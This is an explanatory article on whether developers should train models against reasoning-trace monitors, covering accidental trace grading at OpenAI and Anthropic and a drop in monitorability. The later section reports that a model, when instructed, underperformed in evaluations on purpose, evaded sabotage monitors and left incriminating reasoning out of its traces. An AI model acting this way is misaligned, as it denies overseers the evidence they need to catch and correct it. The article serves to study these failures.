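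Matt MacDermott, an AI safety researcher, uses a toy example to show how much it could matter whether developers use a test to filter models or to train them. Suppose 10% of the models that developers train are aligned, meaning that they pursue what people intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. If the developers discard every model that fails, each remaining model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead train every model to pass, and models can easily learn to do so without becoming aligned, all 1,000 pass and the chance is only 10%.

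The 50% figure holds however many models the developers throw away, as long as the test results don't influence how they train the next one. If they keep adjusting their methods until a model passes, they are also searching against the test, though much more slowly than reinforcement learning would.

Best-of-n sampling falls between these cases. An evaluator that reads the traces of 100 answers and picks the best-looking one may well pick a misleading trace. But the model doesn't change, so its next 100 traces will be as informative as before.

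### The case for some training on traces

Some researchers accept that training against a detector makes the detector less informative, but think the training may still be worthwhile. They note that developers already train models on imperfect judgements of the models' answers, and they consider the resulting models helpful and honest in most contexts. They ask instead which judgements to train on and which to keep for testing.

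MacDermott's example assumes that training models to pass the test does not improve alignment. If it also raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, training would give better results than the 50% from testing and discarding, even though the test would have become useless.

Opponents reply that developers couldn't tell whether this had happened. All 1,000 models pass whether 600 of them are aligned or only 100. To tell the two cases apart, developers need another test they haven't trained on, and opponents think reasoning traces are the best candidate.

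Supporters mostly agree that developers should keep some detectors out of training, and they hope a varied set would leave enough for both training and testing. If three detectors each miss 10% of misbehaviour and their misses are independent, only 0.1% gets past all three, and a model may learn good behaviour more easily than it learns to evade them all. If all three miss the same cases, 10% still gets through. Developers could check for this overlap by training a model against one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at finding the remaining misbehaviour.

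Supporters also distinguish between ways of using a detector. The crudest is to penalise every bad trace. Developers could instead discard the runs in which the model cheated, or work out which principle the cheating violated and teach the model that principle. Discarding runs is milder than a penalty, but the model still learns only from runs the detector accepted, so this can also reinforce cheating that the detector missed.

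Another proposal is to reward only qualities of the trace that don't conflict with the reward for the answer. Rewarding a trace for being readable might be fairly safe, because an unreadable trace rarely earns the model a better result. In the table above, the penalty conflicts with the reward for cheating, and a model can avoid the penalty and still earn the reward by writing a misleading trace. Kaufmann and colleagues make this distinction in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*. The proposal would help only if developers can recognise conflicts in advance, and the conflict in the table exists because they don't know that their test is faulty.

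The two sides disagree most clearly about everyday faults. Supporters most want to use detectors to train away careless work and cheating on tasks, and would generally refuse to deploy a model they caught scheming. Opponents worry about this everyday training in particular because, even if each round improves the product, the traces gradually lose the evidence people would need to catch a scheming model later.

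Opponents also think developers should have to show that a training method leaves traces informative before they use it, rather than use it until someone shows that it doesn't. They cite deliberative alignment, a method in which OpenAI trains a model to imitate traces that reason about its safety rules. A later reinforcement learning stage uses a judge that isn't shown the traces, but the imitation stage still shapes them directly. A researcher with access to versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training thought their traces were easier to read, though this doesn't establish that deliberative alignment was the cause.

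The argument for using several detectors is reasonable, but it supports training on the trace only if something else can replace it as the unscored check. One supporter of some training on the trace also thinks that losing informative traces would make a loss of control over AI significantly more likely. As long as the trace remains the best evidence of what a model is planning, training on other detectors seems the safer way to test the supporters' ideas.

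### What developers do in practice

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading traces during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that it had broken the policy by accident. It uses language models as graders, which read a record of the model's work and produce scores that affect its reward. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, some of these graders had access to traces while OpenAI was training recent models. OpenAI argued that the exposure had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis.

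Anthropic has accidentally scored reasoning traces more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's traces, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after finding the earlier error. Traces can therefore be scored by accident even when a developer has a rule against it, and outsiders usually learn of a lapse only if the developer reports it.

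Traces can also become less informative for other reasons. In December 2025, OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used then did not meaningfully reduce monitorability on average, and that models that reasoned longer tended to be easier to monitor. But on tasks that a model could do with less reasoning, its traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell.

By September 2026 the decline had spread beyond such tasks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.

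Those tests show what Astra can do when instructed, not how often it would do so on its own. But the model's system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, reports that monitorability also fell in OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* adds that Astra's score was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths. Shorter traces are therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop.

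OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the system that raised the flags relied on traces, some of that improvement could come from less revealing traces. Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the system flagged 80 of them, while Astra misbehaved in 60 and the system flagged 40. Flags would have halved, but misbehaviour would have fallen by only 40%.

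OpenAI still monitors full records of Astra's work, including its traces, during internal use, and has a similar system for external users when the model uses tools. It also says the results make it more important to develop ways of checking alignment that don't depend on the traces.

Astra's design raises a separate concern because it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. This lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

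A standard would need measurements that developers can compare. OpenAI has added monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and published part of its test suite so that other developers can report their own. Some of the tests use private or restricted data.
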